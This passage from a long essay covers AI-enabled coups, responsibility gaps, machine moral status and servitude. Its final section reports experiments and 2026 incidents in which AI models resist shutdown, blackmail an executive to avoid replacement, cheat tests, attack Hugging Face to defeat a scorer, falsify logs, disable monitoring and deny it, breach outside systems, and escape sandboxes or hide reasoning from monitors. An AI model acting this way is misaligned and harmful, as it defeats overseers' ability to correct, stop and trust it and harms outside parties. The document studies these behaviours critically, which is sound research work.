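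Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. A developer could secretly train a system to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and the loyalty could spread if that system helped build its successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

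None of these routes requires the AI to disobey. People who fear escape want a machine that does what its operators intend and stops when they tell it to. I. J. Good called such a machine docile. But a docile machine would also carry out an order that a decent soldier would refuse. The two dangers pull apart when one compares how different systems would respond to the same operator:

| How the AI behaves | If the operator orders it to stop | If the operator orders a coup |
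|---|---|---|
| It obeys every order | It stops | It helps |
| It refuses seriously unlawful orders but never resists being stopped | It stops | It refuses |
| It acts on its own judgement | It may resist | It may refuse, help or take power itself |

The middle row seems to offer a solution, because an AI can decline to act without resisting shutdown. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar favour something like it. They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and they want military systems to follow the law instead of the wishes of particular officials. An AI that judges whether orders are lawful will sometimes be wrong, and might refuse a legitimate order in an emergency. That risk may be acceptable, as it is with human soldiers.

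A harder problem is that developers need to be able to retrain an AI in case it has the wrong aims, but a would-be dictator could use the same access to train away its refusal to help. Making the refusal permanent would prevent this, but developers would then be unable to correct mistakes in it. The arrangement in the middle row is therefore safe only if no single person or small group can retrain the system alone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accordingly want outsiders to check systems for secret loyalties, and several bodies to share access to the most dangerous capabilities.

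The trade-off is sharpest if the AI obeys perfectly. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI was less loyal than it seemed, the plotters would have made it very easy for the AI to take power for itself and escape human control, which its obedience was supposed to prevent.

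This argument is about what future AI could make possible, and it does not show that a coup is likely. Plotters would need machines that could use force as well as plan, and they would have to overcome rivals with their own AI. But they would not need to replace every soldier and official, since replacing those most likely to refuse might be enough.

### Harm that nobody chose

The argument that technology gives some people power over others is harder to apply to harm that nobody wanted than to a coup or a monopoly, where someone wants or profits from the outcome. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does.

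*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates his reasoning and applies it to AI agents. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that keeps learning may act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, and its user does not fully control it either. Society must then ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does. The law cannot simply blame an AI agent, because the agent lacks legal personhood, so it might commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

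Johnson and Noorman reply that if such a gap appears, people will have caused it by deciding to use machines without knowing how they would behave. People can understand in general how a machine learns even if they cannot predict each action, and they have to decide whether it is reliable enough for its task. Johnson and Noorman therefore argue that people should treat an artificial agent as a system of people and machines. When a hospital uses a robot that finds its own way around the wards, engineers are responsible for testing it, the hospital for training its operators, and the buyer for checking that it fits the hospital's procedures. Johnson and Noorman also cite a proposal by Mamdani and Pitt that an agent's owner should accept responsibility for everything it might do on the owner's behalf, without having to approve each action.

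This is an option that Matthias's dilemma leaves out. A society can allow the machine and decide beforehand who will answer for it, much as it can make dog owners pay for bites they did not expect. But paying for damage does not settle everything people mean by responsibility. *AUDITA* (2026) lists four gaps that later writers have distinguished:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
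- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain to those affected why it happened.
- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain it to the public.
- **Active responsibility:** nobody recognises a duty to prevent it.

Johnson and Noorman deal best with the last of these, since they assign duties before anything goes wrong. Their reply is less helpful on blame. Perhaps nobody deserves blame if the engineers and the hospital all took reasonable care, though the same is true of many ordinary accidents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls writers who think existing institutions can cope with such cases "deflationists", and calls Matthias a "fatalist". *AUDITA* proposes a system that would provide evidence for explanations by tracing the causes of a harmful outcome through records of what each agent did.

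Responsibility is harder to assign when agents trigger each other's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that responsibility in current agent systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable". It could lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered its action or the organisation that deployed it. An earlier case is the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated high-speed trading probably played a part. People had decided to let programs trade at that speed, although no trader planned the crash and it made no one a master. Regulators responded with new curbs, including automatic halts to trading. Johnson and Noorman's approach works well here because it directs attention to people who could change the rules.

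This view works less well if nobody can change anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an autonomous AI may have no human operator, and proposes holding the AI itself accountable, or an associated entity such as its owner "if one can be found". Johnson and Noorman reject the idea that machines can be responsible. Even if they are wrong, penalising an AI by seizing its money or shutting it down works only if someone can still reach it.

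A person can be responsible for something without being able to stop it. A camper who drops a match in a dry forest is responsible for the fire but may be unable to put it out. Johnson and Noorman may therefore be right that people are responsible for every agent they release, and Aguirre may also be right that people could not control a superintelligent one. The owners' power is the main danger as long as their orders work. If the orders stop working, identifying the owners will show who is to blame but will not restore control.

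## The view that servant and master are the wrong roles

### Useful because it can think

One paragraph before its line about the slave becoming the master, the President's Commission asked whether genetic engineering could produce "a group of virtual slaves", partly human and partly animal, to do people's bidding. The commissioners saw a paradox. Such creatures' greater ability to think and feel would make them more valuable than any existing animal, but it would also make it harder to justify keeping them as servants. The commissioners would not dismiss the worry as fanciful, because people had inflicted so much needless suffering on other animals.

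Brain researchers now face a version of this paradox. They cannot do most experiments on living people's brains, so they use substitutes, such as animals with some human brain cells, or organoids, which are small clusters of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Greely, in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, points out that if the substitutes become "too good", they may deserve some of the protection that limits research on people. Savulescu and Sawai (2023), in *Animus*, review experiments in which researchers put human brain organoids into infant rats. The tissue became part of the rats' brains and affected their behaviour. *Ethical review key considerations for organoid applications in biomedical research* (2026) also considers connecting organoids to robots or AI systems.

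Intelligence and feeling seem to have developed together in animals, but they may not go together in machines. A robot nurse would do better work if it could recognise pain, but it might recognise pain without feeling any. People could then have a capable servant and owe it nothing. But if a machine's abilities do bring feelings with them, the paradox applies to machines as well.

### What Frankenstein owed his creature

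Koplin and Massie (2020) think people miss the main lesson of *Frankenstein* when they use it to warn against meddling with nature, as they usually do in debates about science. In *Revisiting the lessons of Frankenstein*, they mention the label "China's Frankenstein" for He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies. In a longer article, *Lessons from Frankenstein 200 years on*, they argue that Victor's discovery might have saved lives, and that his most serious fault was failing to consider what he would owe the creature. He gave it no name, shelter, medical care or company of its own kind. He accepted no duties towards it, though researchers today accept at least modest duties towards laboratory animals.

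Koplin and Massie base these duties on interests. A chicken, unlike a rock, has a stake in how people treat it because it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that are good or bad for it. They would give some consideration to anything that has a realistic possibility of being sentient, and perhaps more if its mental abilities are greater. They also reject the idea that a maker owes little to a being because he made it for his own purposes.

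Their other lesson is that disgust is a poor guide. Everyone who sees the creature recoils from it, and only a blind man responds differently. This is good advice about organoids and chimeras, their main subjects, but machines can mislead people by charming them. A chatbot that writes movingly about its loneliness may attract sympathy without feeling anything.

### Robots as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants builders to make sure that no robot ever has claims on its owner. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she explains that by slaves she means "servants you own", not people you own. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and she was astonished by how many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical.

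Bryson thinks this sort of sympathy has drawbacks. People have limited time for friendships and may spend it on machines that cannot return their friendship. Treating a machine as responsible also lets the people behind it avoid blame. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station. When a train fails to stop there at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

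Bryson therefore puts the moral burden on builders. They should continuously back up a robot's memory elsewhere and give it a mass-produced body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person instead of a robot from a burning building. They should also avoid making it look human. A robot needs to detect when it cannot reach its goal, but its designers can have it treat the failure as a planning problem rather than as something distressing.

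Bryson is closer to Koplin and Massie than her title suggests. She does not defend owning beings that can suffer, and she thinks it would be wrong to build robots that people owed personhood to. Her rule implies that Victor Frankenstein should not have made his creature. But builders may not know whether they have followed this rule. Bryson writes that people determine a robot's goals and desires, if only by specifying how it learns. Developers of large AI models choose the training, but they have to test the result to find out how it behaves. There is no agreed test for sentience, so they could make something with interests by accident.

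### Servants who enjoy serving

The philosopher Steve Petersen accepts that machines could one day be people in the full moral sense, but thinks it might still be right to make them as servants. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen (2011) imagines a "Person-o-Matic" that can build a person to almost any specification, from either biological molecules or metal and plastic. His first button makes an ordinary child from a couple's DNA, which he thinks is hardly worse than existing fertility treatment. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, and another makes someone who likes nothing more than helping others. The most controversial buttons make people who love doing laundry or running a clean sewer.

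At each step Petersen asks what has changed that could make pressing the button wrong. Nobody chooses the desires they are born with, and he sees no reason why desires from a designer should be less a person's own than desires from evolution. Breeders gave labradors their love of fetching, but the dogs themselves still want to fetch.

One objection is that a life spent doing laundry is a poor one. Petersen replies that the launderer cannot complain of missing a better life as a sculptor, because pressing the sculptor button would have made somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. He grants that it might still be better to make the sculptor. But someone who can press both buttons doesn't have to choose, and people do not usually think it wrong to create a worthwhile life just because a better one is possible.

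Petersen's servants would have claims on their masters. If they reasoned their way out of their love of laundry, it would be wrong to make them continue. If people gave up wearing clothes, the masters would have a duty to supply the servants with unnecessarily dirty clothes to wash. He ends by admitting that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about all this, although he cannot find a good enough argument for the feeling.

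In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) tries to supply one. He imagines AI systems that have moral status and are about as intelligent as people. They want only to serve, enjoy serving, and may leave whenever they like. Bales argues that they would still lack autonomy, for two reasons.

One reason is that such a system's wants all derive from people's. It wants to vacuum because a person wants a clean room, and to cook because a person wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain, though she has some other wishes and the AI has none. Bryson counts it as an advantage that all a robot's goals come from people, but Bales thinks this would wrong a robot that had moral status.

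The other reason concerns where the AI's wants came from. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a contented but not very industrious student, so that she becomes as hard-working as her colleague Ann. The two now think much alike, but the dean has damaged Beth's autonomy. Bales thinks that makers similarly disrespect an AI when they shape its will to serve their own desires.

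Bales also replies to the non-identity argument. People can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier. And a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would wrong the child, even if its life was worth living.

These cases show that the non-identity argument is not decisive, but they support Bales's own conclusion less well. Beth had her own outlook before the dean changed it, and an enslaved child would grow up wanting to be free. The willing servant has no earlier or hidden wishes to override. Bales's argument about borrowed desires avoids this difficulty, but he says it applies to an AI whose goal is service, not to one that simply loves laundry. His only argument against Petersen's launderer is the one from origins, which is the weaker of the two. Bales admits that he may be wrong, and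 that autonomy may matter only because of something peculiar to human beings.

### What giving orders does to people

The feminist objection to robot servants applies whether or not the robots mind serving. Amazon's digital assistant Alexa has a female voice, does work that employers used to give to female secretaries, and complies even when its user is aggressive. By January 2019, customers had bought more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Wagman and Parks (2021), in *Beyond the Command*, argue that when designers make a machine human-like and totally subservient, they present the relation of master and slave as legitimate. Wagman and Parks add that the industry already treats some of its human workers, such as content moderators, as if they were parts of a machine.

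They find similar problems in treating robots as tools, companions or pets, because people remain in control. They want designers to create "social machines" instead, a separate kind of "other" in a fairer relationship with people. Their examples come from artists. Kelly Dobson reprogrammed a blender to spin faster when a person growls at it at a higher pitch, so that the person has to learn the machine's language. Stephanie Dinkins holds long conversations about racism and emotions with Bina48, a robot in the form of a black woman.

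Wagman and Parks call Bryson's position deeply problematic. Bryson had already argued that dehumanisation is wrong only when people do it to human beings. That addresses whether the robot is wronged, but not the worry about what people learn from giving orders. Experiments are needed to find out whether they learn anything harmful, and Wagman and Parks offer none showing that people who shout at Alexa treat other people worse. Petersen, discussing a related worry about artificial people, thinks education could prevent it.

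Their idea of a fair relationship with a machine is also unclear. They say machines have agency, but take the term from the sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom even a kettle has agency because it boils water. A machine with this kind of agency can change people's lives, but it does not follow that anyone can be unfair to it, any more than to a kettle. The argument is more convincing when it concerns people, and there it partly agrees with Bryson, who also wants machines that don't imitate human beings. Alexa's human voice goes against both her advice and theirs.

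### Conscience in place of obedience

Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, objects to the servant role because obedience is not enough for the work people will give AI agents. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg principles held that orders do not excuse a person who could have made a moral choice. People do not consider doctors, soldiers or civil servants safe just because they do what they are told. Boland wants developers to train and test agents in professional ethics, and expects the public to accept this earliest in areas such as triage, where someone must decide which casualties to treat first. He thinks AI needs moral judgement whether or not it is conscious.

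This is a reasonable case for letting AI refuse some orders. Boland goes further and treats models' attempts at blackmail and sabotage of a shutdown in tests as early signs of ethical reasoning. His comparison with the professions doesn't support that. A surgeon may refuse an operation she thinks is wrong, but she may not blackmail the manager who suspends her. The public can trust professionals partly because someone can investigate and remove them, so the comparison supports an AI that refuses some orders but still lets people correct it.

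Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. Bryson reaches much the same conclusion about responsibility without religious premises. Boland's view is compatible with this, because he allows that companies and users may bear the final responsibility for what an agent does.

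The Pope's warning is strongest against a company that wants to blame its software, and weaker as an argument against protecting a machine that could suffer. Laws against cruelty protect animals without holding them responsible for anything, so a government could protect such a machine and still hold its makers responsible.

### If the machine is the stronger party

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed giving up the servant role. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people will not be able to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive, and that developers should try to give it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. He argued that the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He did not claim to know how to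 build such an instinct. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency.

Babies have only limited control over their mothers. A baby's crying gets it food, but a good mother takes the scissors away however loudly it cries. An AI that cared about people in this way might keep them safe but constantly overrule them. Mothers also expect their children to grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might always depend on the AI. People would still have a master under Hinton's proposal, although a kind one would be much better than a superintelligence that does not care about them at all.

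In *The Value of Life* (1985), the bioethicist John Harris defined a person as any being capable of valuing its own existence, a definition that could include a machine. In *The “Life” of the Mind* (2024), he was still asking whether there could be persons who are not biologically alive.

In between, he and his co-authors David Lawrence and César Palacios-González asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) whether it is safe to assume that superintelligent persons would have the same reasons to respect people as people would have to respect them. The article's subtitle, *The Shylock Syndrome*, recalls the moneylender in Shakespeare's *The Merchant of Venice*, who appeals to what all human bodies have in common when he says that Jews, like Christians, bleed when pricked. A machine does not bleed, so people would need another argument. Harris returned to the subject in *Reading The Minds of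 Those Who Never Lived. Enhanced Beings* (2019). According to the philosopher Sven Nyholm's commentary, *Other Minds, Other Intelligences* (2019), Harris discusses both whether a superintelligent AI should receive moral consideration and how people might convince such an AI that they deserve it too.

### Revolt and escape

Unlike a revolt, an escape from control does not require a grievance. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" had no grievance, but it still flooded the house. Changing the roles of servant and master can remove a grievance, but it does not make a machine easier to stop.

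| Proposal | What it assumes about machines' interests | What happens to the fear of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Own robots as property | Builders can make robots that have none | Robots have no reason to revolt, but could still escape |
| Care for what one makes | Sentient creations have them | Good treatment removes one motive for revolt |
| Design servants who love their work | Machines could have them, and designers could fit them to the job | It becomes a fear of design mistakes |
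| Avoid making willing servants | Intelligent machines with moral status have an interest in autonomy | It may grow, because AI with its own aims may oppose people |
| Build social machines | The proposal leaves this open | People stop aiming for control, but could still suffer from losing it |
| Replace obedience with conscience | Good judgement does not require them | It becomes a fear of bad judgement |
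| Give AI maternal care | AI must care about people's interests, whatever its own are | People accept the reversal and rely on AI's kindness |
| Keep responsibility with people | AI should not have rights or legal personhood | It remains, and people must keep oversight |

Bryson's proposal comes closest to removing the fear, but only the fear of revolt, and only if her builders succeed. Petersen's could do the same for machines that have feelings. But a servant that loved laundry enough would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it had no complaint about its treatment. Its makers would have to limit its love of laundry or give it a stronger wish to let people correct it. A machine that feels nothing poses the same misalignment problem.

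Bales's objection makes that problem harder. On his account, an AI with moral status would be more autonomous if it had many desires of its own and could give some of them up. People who fear escape want an AI whose aims stay close to theirs. Bales recognises this conflict and notes that an AI that pursues only what people want is more useful and less likely to harm them. His alternative, which Bryson also wants, is to avoid creating AI that has moral status, but he doubts that developers could be confident of this while they build ever more sophisticated systems.

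## Do AI agents act against the people who run them?

An AI agent can act against its operators without resenting them. It does so if it continues with something it has identified in its written reasoning as forbidden, hides what it has done, or makes it harder for people to intervene. Agents have done all of these things, first in experiments and then, in 2026, on real computer systems. People who fear that AI will escape control see this as machines beginning to pursue their own aims, while those who regard AI as a tool see it as software that someone set up badly.

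### Two experiments from 2025

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let people turn them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a 2026 paper, describes the test. A model worked through a series of questions, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned it that the next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

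In its first published results, Palisade explicitly instructed three OpenAI models to allow the shutdown and ran each 100 times. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. When Palisade removed the instruction as a control, all three resisted more often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then resisted too, in 3 and 9 runs respectively. Palisade later tested thirteen models and found resistance rates as high as 97% in some versions of the test. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance, and telling a model that it would never run again increased it.

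*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some models resist in some situations from the claim that future models will resist when doing so would lead to catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim, but inferring the second from it requires much more argument.

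In its June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

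The researchers also varied the model's apparent reasons for acting. Some models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even when their goals did not conflict with the company's. In control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, most models did not resort to blackmail, but a few occasionally did. Telling Claude Opus 4 directly not to do such things reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

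In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and said it knew of no such case in real use. The high rates are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur in an ordinary office, because the researchers placed the secret next to the threat and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced.

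Both experiments are now history. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and Anthropic's remark about real use is out of date.

### Newer tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran some of the follow-ups to these experiments. In AISI's sabotage tests, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its own reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either, so the tendency does not simply grow with each new model. AISI tested only a limited number of scenarios, and its results may make the models look safer than they are if the models recognised that they were being tested.

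Another AISI study found that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the reported rates are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI thought might reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

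In similar cases a year earlier, models cheated on tests run by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR read the reasoning the models had written and concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that they were aware users did not want them to cheat, and cheated anyway. What a model writes while it is working is stronger evidence than its answer to a question afterwards, which may be only a plausible excuse.

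### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software by using a particular flaw. To prove it has succeeded, the agent retrieves a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some agents had impossible tasks because the test's developers had included flaws that did not allow a break-in.

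Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

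Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by cheating. Within hours, the group had found a way to produce the flags. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the flags would have been enough to pass.

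OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues, who saw far more of the agents' messages and reasoning, thought that stealing answers was not the main aim.

The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the first agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

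In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but they joined it anyway. They researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. At least one agent refused to join and described another agent's activity as "malicious", in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong.

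The 1,200 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but most of the others may never have found the board. The vast majority of agents using it on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part in the attack. That proportion is a better guide to what such agents do when they have the opportunity, though the agents on the board had influenced one another and were not 700 independent cases.

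OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI called one of the models the "highly-persistent internal model".

The outside investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the final week.

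A later incident, outside those dates, targeted OpenAI itself. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These agents interfered directly with the people running them, rather than with an outsider like Hugging Face.

### Other incidents in 2026

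In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an agent can harm people who have nothing to do with its task. Without seeing the agent's reasoning, however, we cannot tell whether it misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

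In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). These are only two cases, but they matter more than most because people who cannot see what an agent is doing are less able to stop it.

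Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and judged only the same four incidents to be serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's own tests, although an earlier search had missed one of the four, and the reviewer was from the same family of models as the agents it reviewed.

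The configuration error does not explain an incident at AISI, where researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that in a few runs, agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. One agent submitted malicious code to a software developer, who rejected it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no resulting harm. In this incident and the other four, Claude was running without its usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what it could do.

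METR had already found such behaviour elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of incidents across the major developers.

### Why the agents did it

Careless instructions and setup explain part of this record. Someone gave OpenAI's agents impossible tasks, someone connected Claude to the internet by mistake, and Palisade's models resisted less when the instruction to allow shutdown was clearer. Anthropic gave Congress a similar explanation for its own incidents in a letter it later walked back, blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

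A misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but it does not fully explain what Claude did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. The other was a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Careless instructions also do not explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents had already recognised, and written down, that it was outside their tasks.

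The models may also be role-playing. Their training text includes stories about rebellious machines, and a scenario that resembles one may prompt a model to continue the story. This could explain why the models Palisade tested resisted more when they were told they would never run again. It might also explain the tone of some messages at OpenAI. One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", as a character in a story might. This is not evidence that the agent felt anything.

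In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models misbehaved because they thought a scene was fictional. In Anthropic's later incidents, however, the belief that everything was simulated may have made harm more likely. These results are compatible because a model trying to pass a test should do what it expects its testers to reward, which means refusing to blackmail anyone in a test of honesty and hacking in a hacking test.

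The role-play explanation would not be very reassuring even if it were correct, because a machine playing a hacker on a real network does the same damage as one that intends harm.

Over-persistence fits the Hugging Face case best. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly and expected to be scored, and at least one of the models was unusually persistent. The agents put enormous effort into passing, and no one has shown that they sought anything from Hugging Face except information that would help them pass. The apprentice's broom fetched water in much the same way, although it never tried to hide what it was doing.

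OpenAI's word "benign" is still too generous. The theory of instrumental convergence applies to almost any goal, and these agents gathered resources and tried to remove obstacles just to get a passing mark. If this was over-persistence, it is a mild form of what people who fear AI escape had predicted. It is easier to tolerate because the goal ends with the task.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain as persistence on a task. Agents risked their own scores to help the group, and in 2025 some models resorted to blackmail when the only thing at stake was their replacement. These agents and models may have had goals beyond the task. However, agents that believed they were already disqualified had little to lose by helping the others, and might have benefited from any general method of cheating the group found. The blackmail scenario is also the one that most resembles fiction. Nobody has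 shown that any of these models pursued the same hidden aim across unrelated tasks, which would be much stronger evidence that a model had its own goals.

The end of the attack does not settle the question either. Activity on the board fell sharply after 12 July, but many of the agents' runs terminated then. Those agents would have stopped whether they had finished their task or still had plans.

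The explanations can also combine, since a careless instruction may create an opening that only a persistent agent uses. Researchers could separate them by repeating an incident in a safe setting and changing one feature at a time:

| Change to the test | If the misconduct mostly stops | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| State plainly what the agent may not do | Careless instructions were the main cause | The agent disregards limits that it understands |
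| Give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible | Over-persistence was the main cause | The agent wants something other than the score |
| Remove details that recall stories about rebellious AI | Role-play was the main cause | The agent does not need a dramatic script |
| Give the agent unrelated tasks | The aim belonged to the original task | A lasting goal becomes more likely, if the same aim recurs |

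In the blackmail study's version of the first test, direct instructions prevented most of Claude Opus 4's blackmail but left a rate of 37%, so unclear instructions were at most part of the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of the 2026 incidents to establish what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Training records could help where behaviour is ambiguous. If they showed that developers had rewarded a model for passing tests by any means, that would largely explain its over-persistence.

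All of these tests are less informative if the agent can recognise them, because good behaviour put on for a test could be mistaken for an effect of clearer instructions.

### Limited ability and weaker oversight

An agent with bad aims does little harm if it is not capable enough to carry them out. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about would probably do little harm, and that Anthropic was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about the tests behind an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6.

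In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

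The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their verdict is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2026 but much less so about later ones. If an agent is safe because it lacks ability, a more capable successor with the same tendencies may not be safe.

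For now, people rely on noticing misconduct in time to stop it. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report AISI published in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

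One of these properties is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

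The researchers also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the times it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unreleased model that AISI did not identify.

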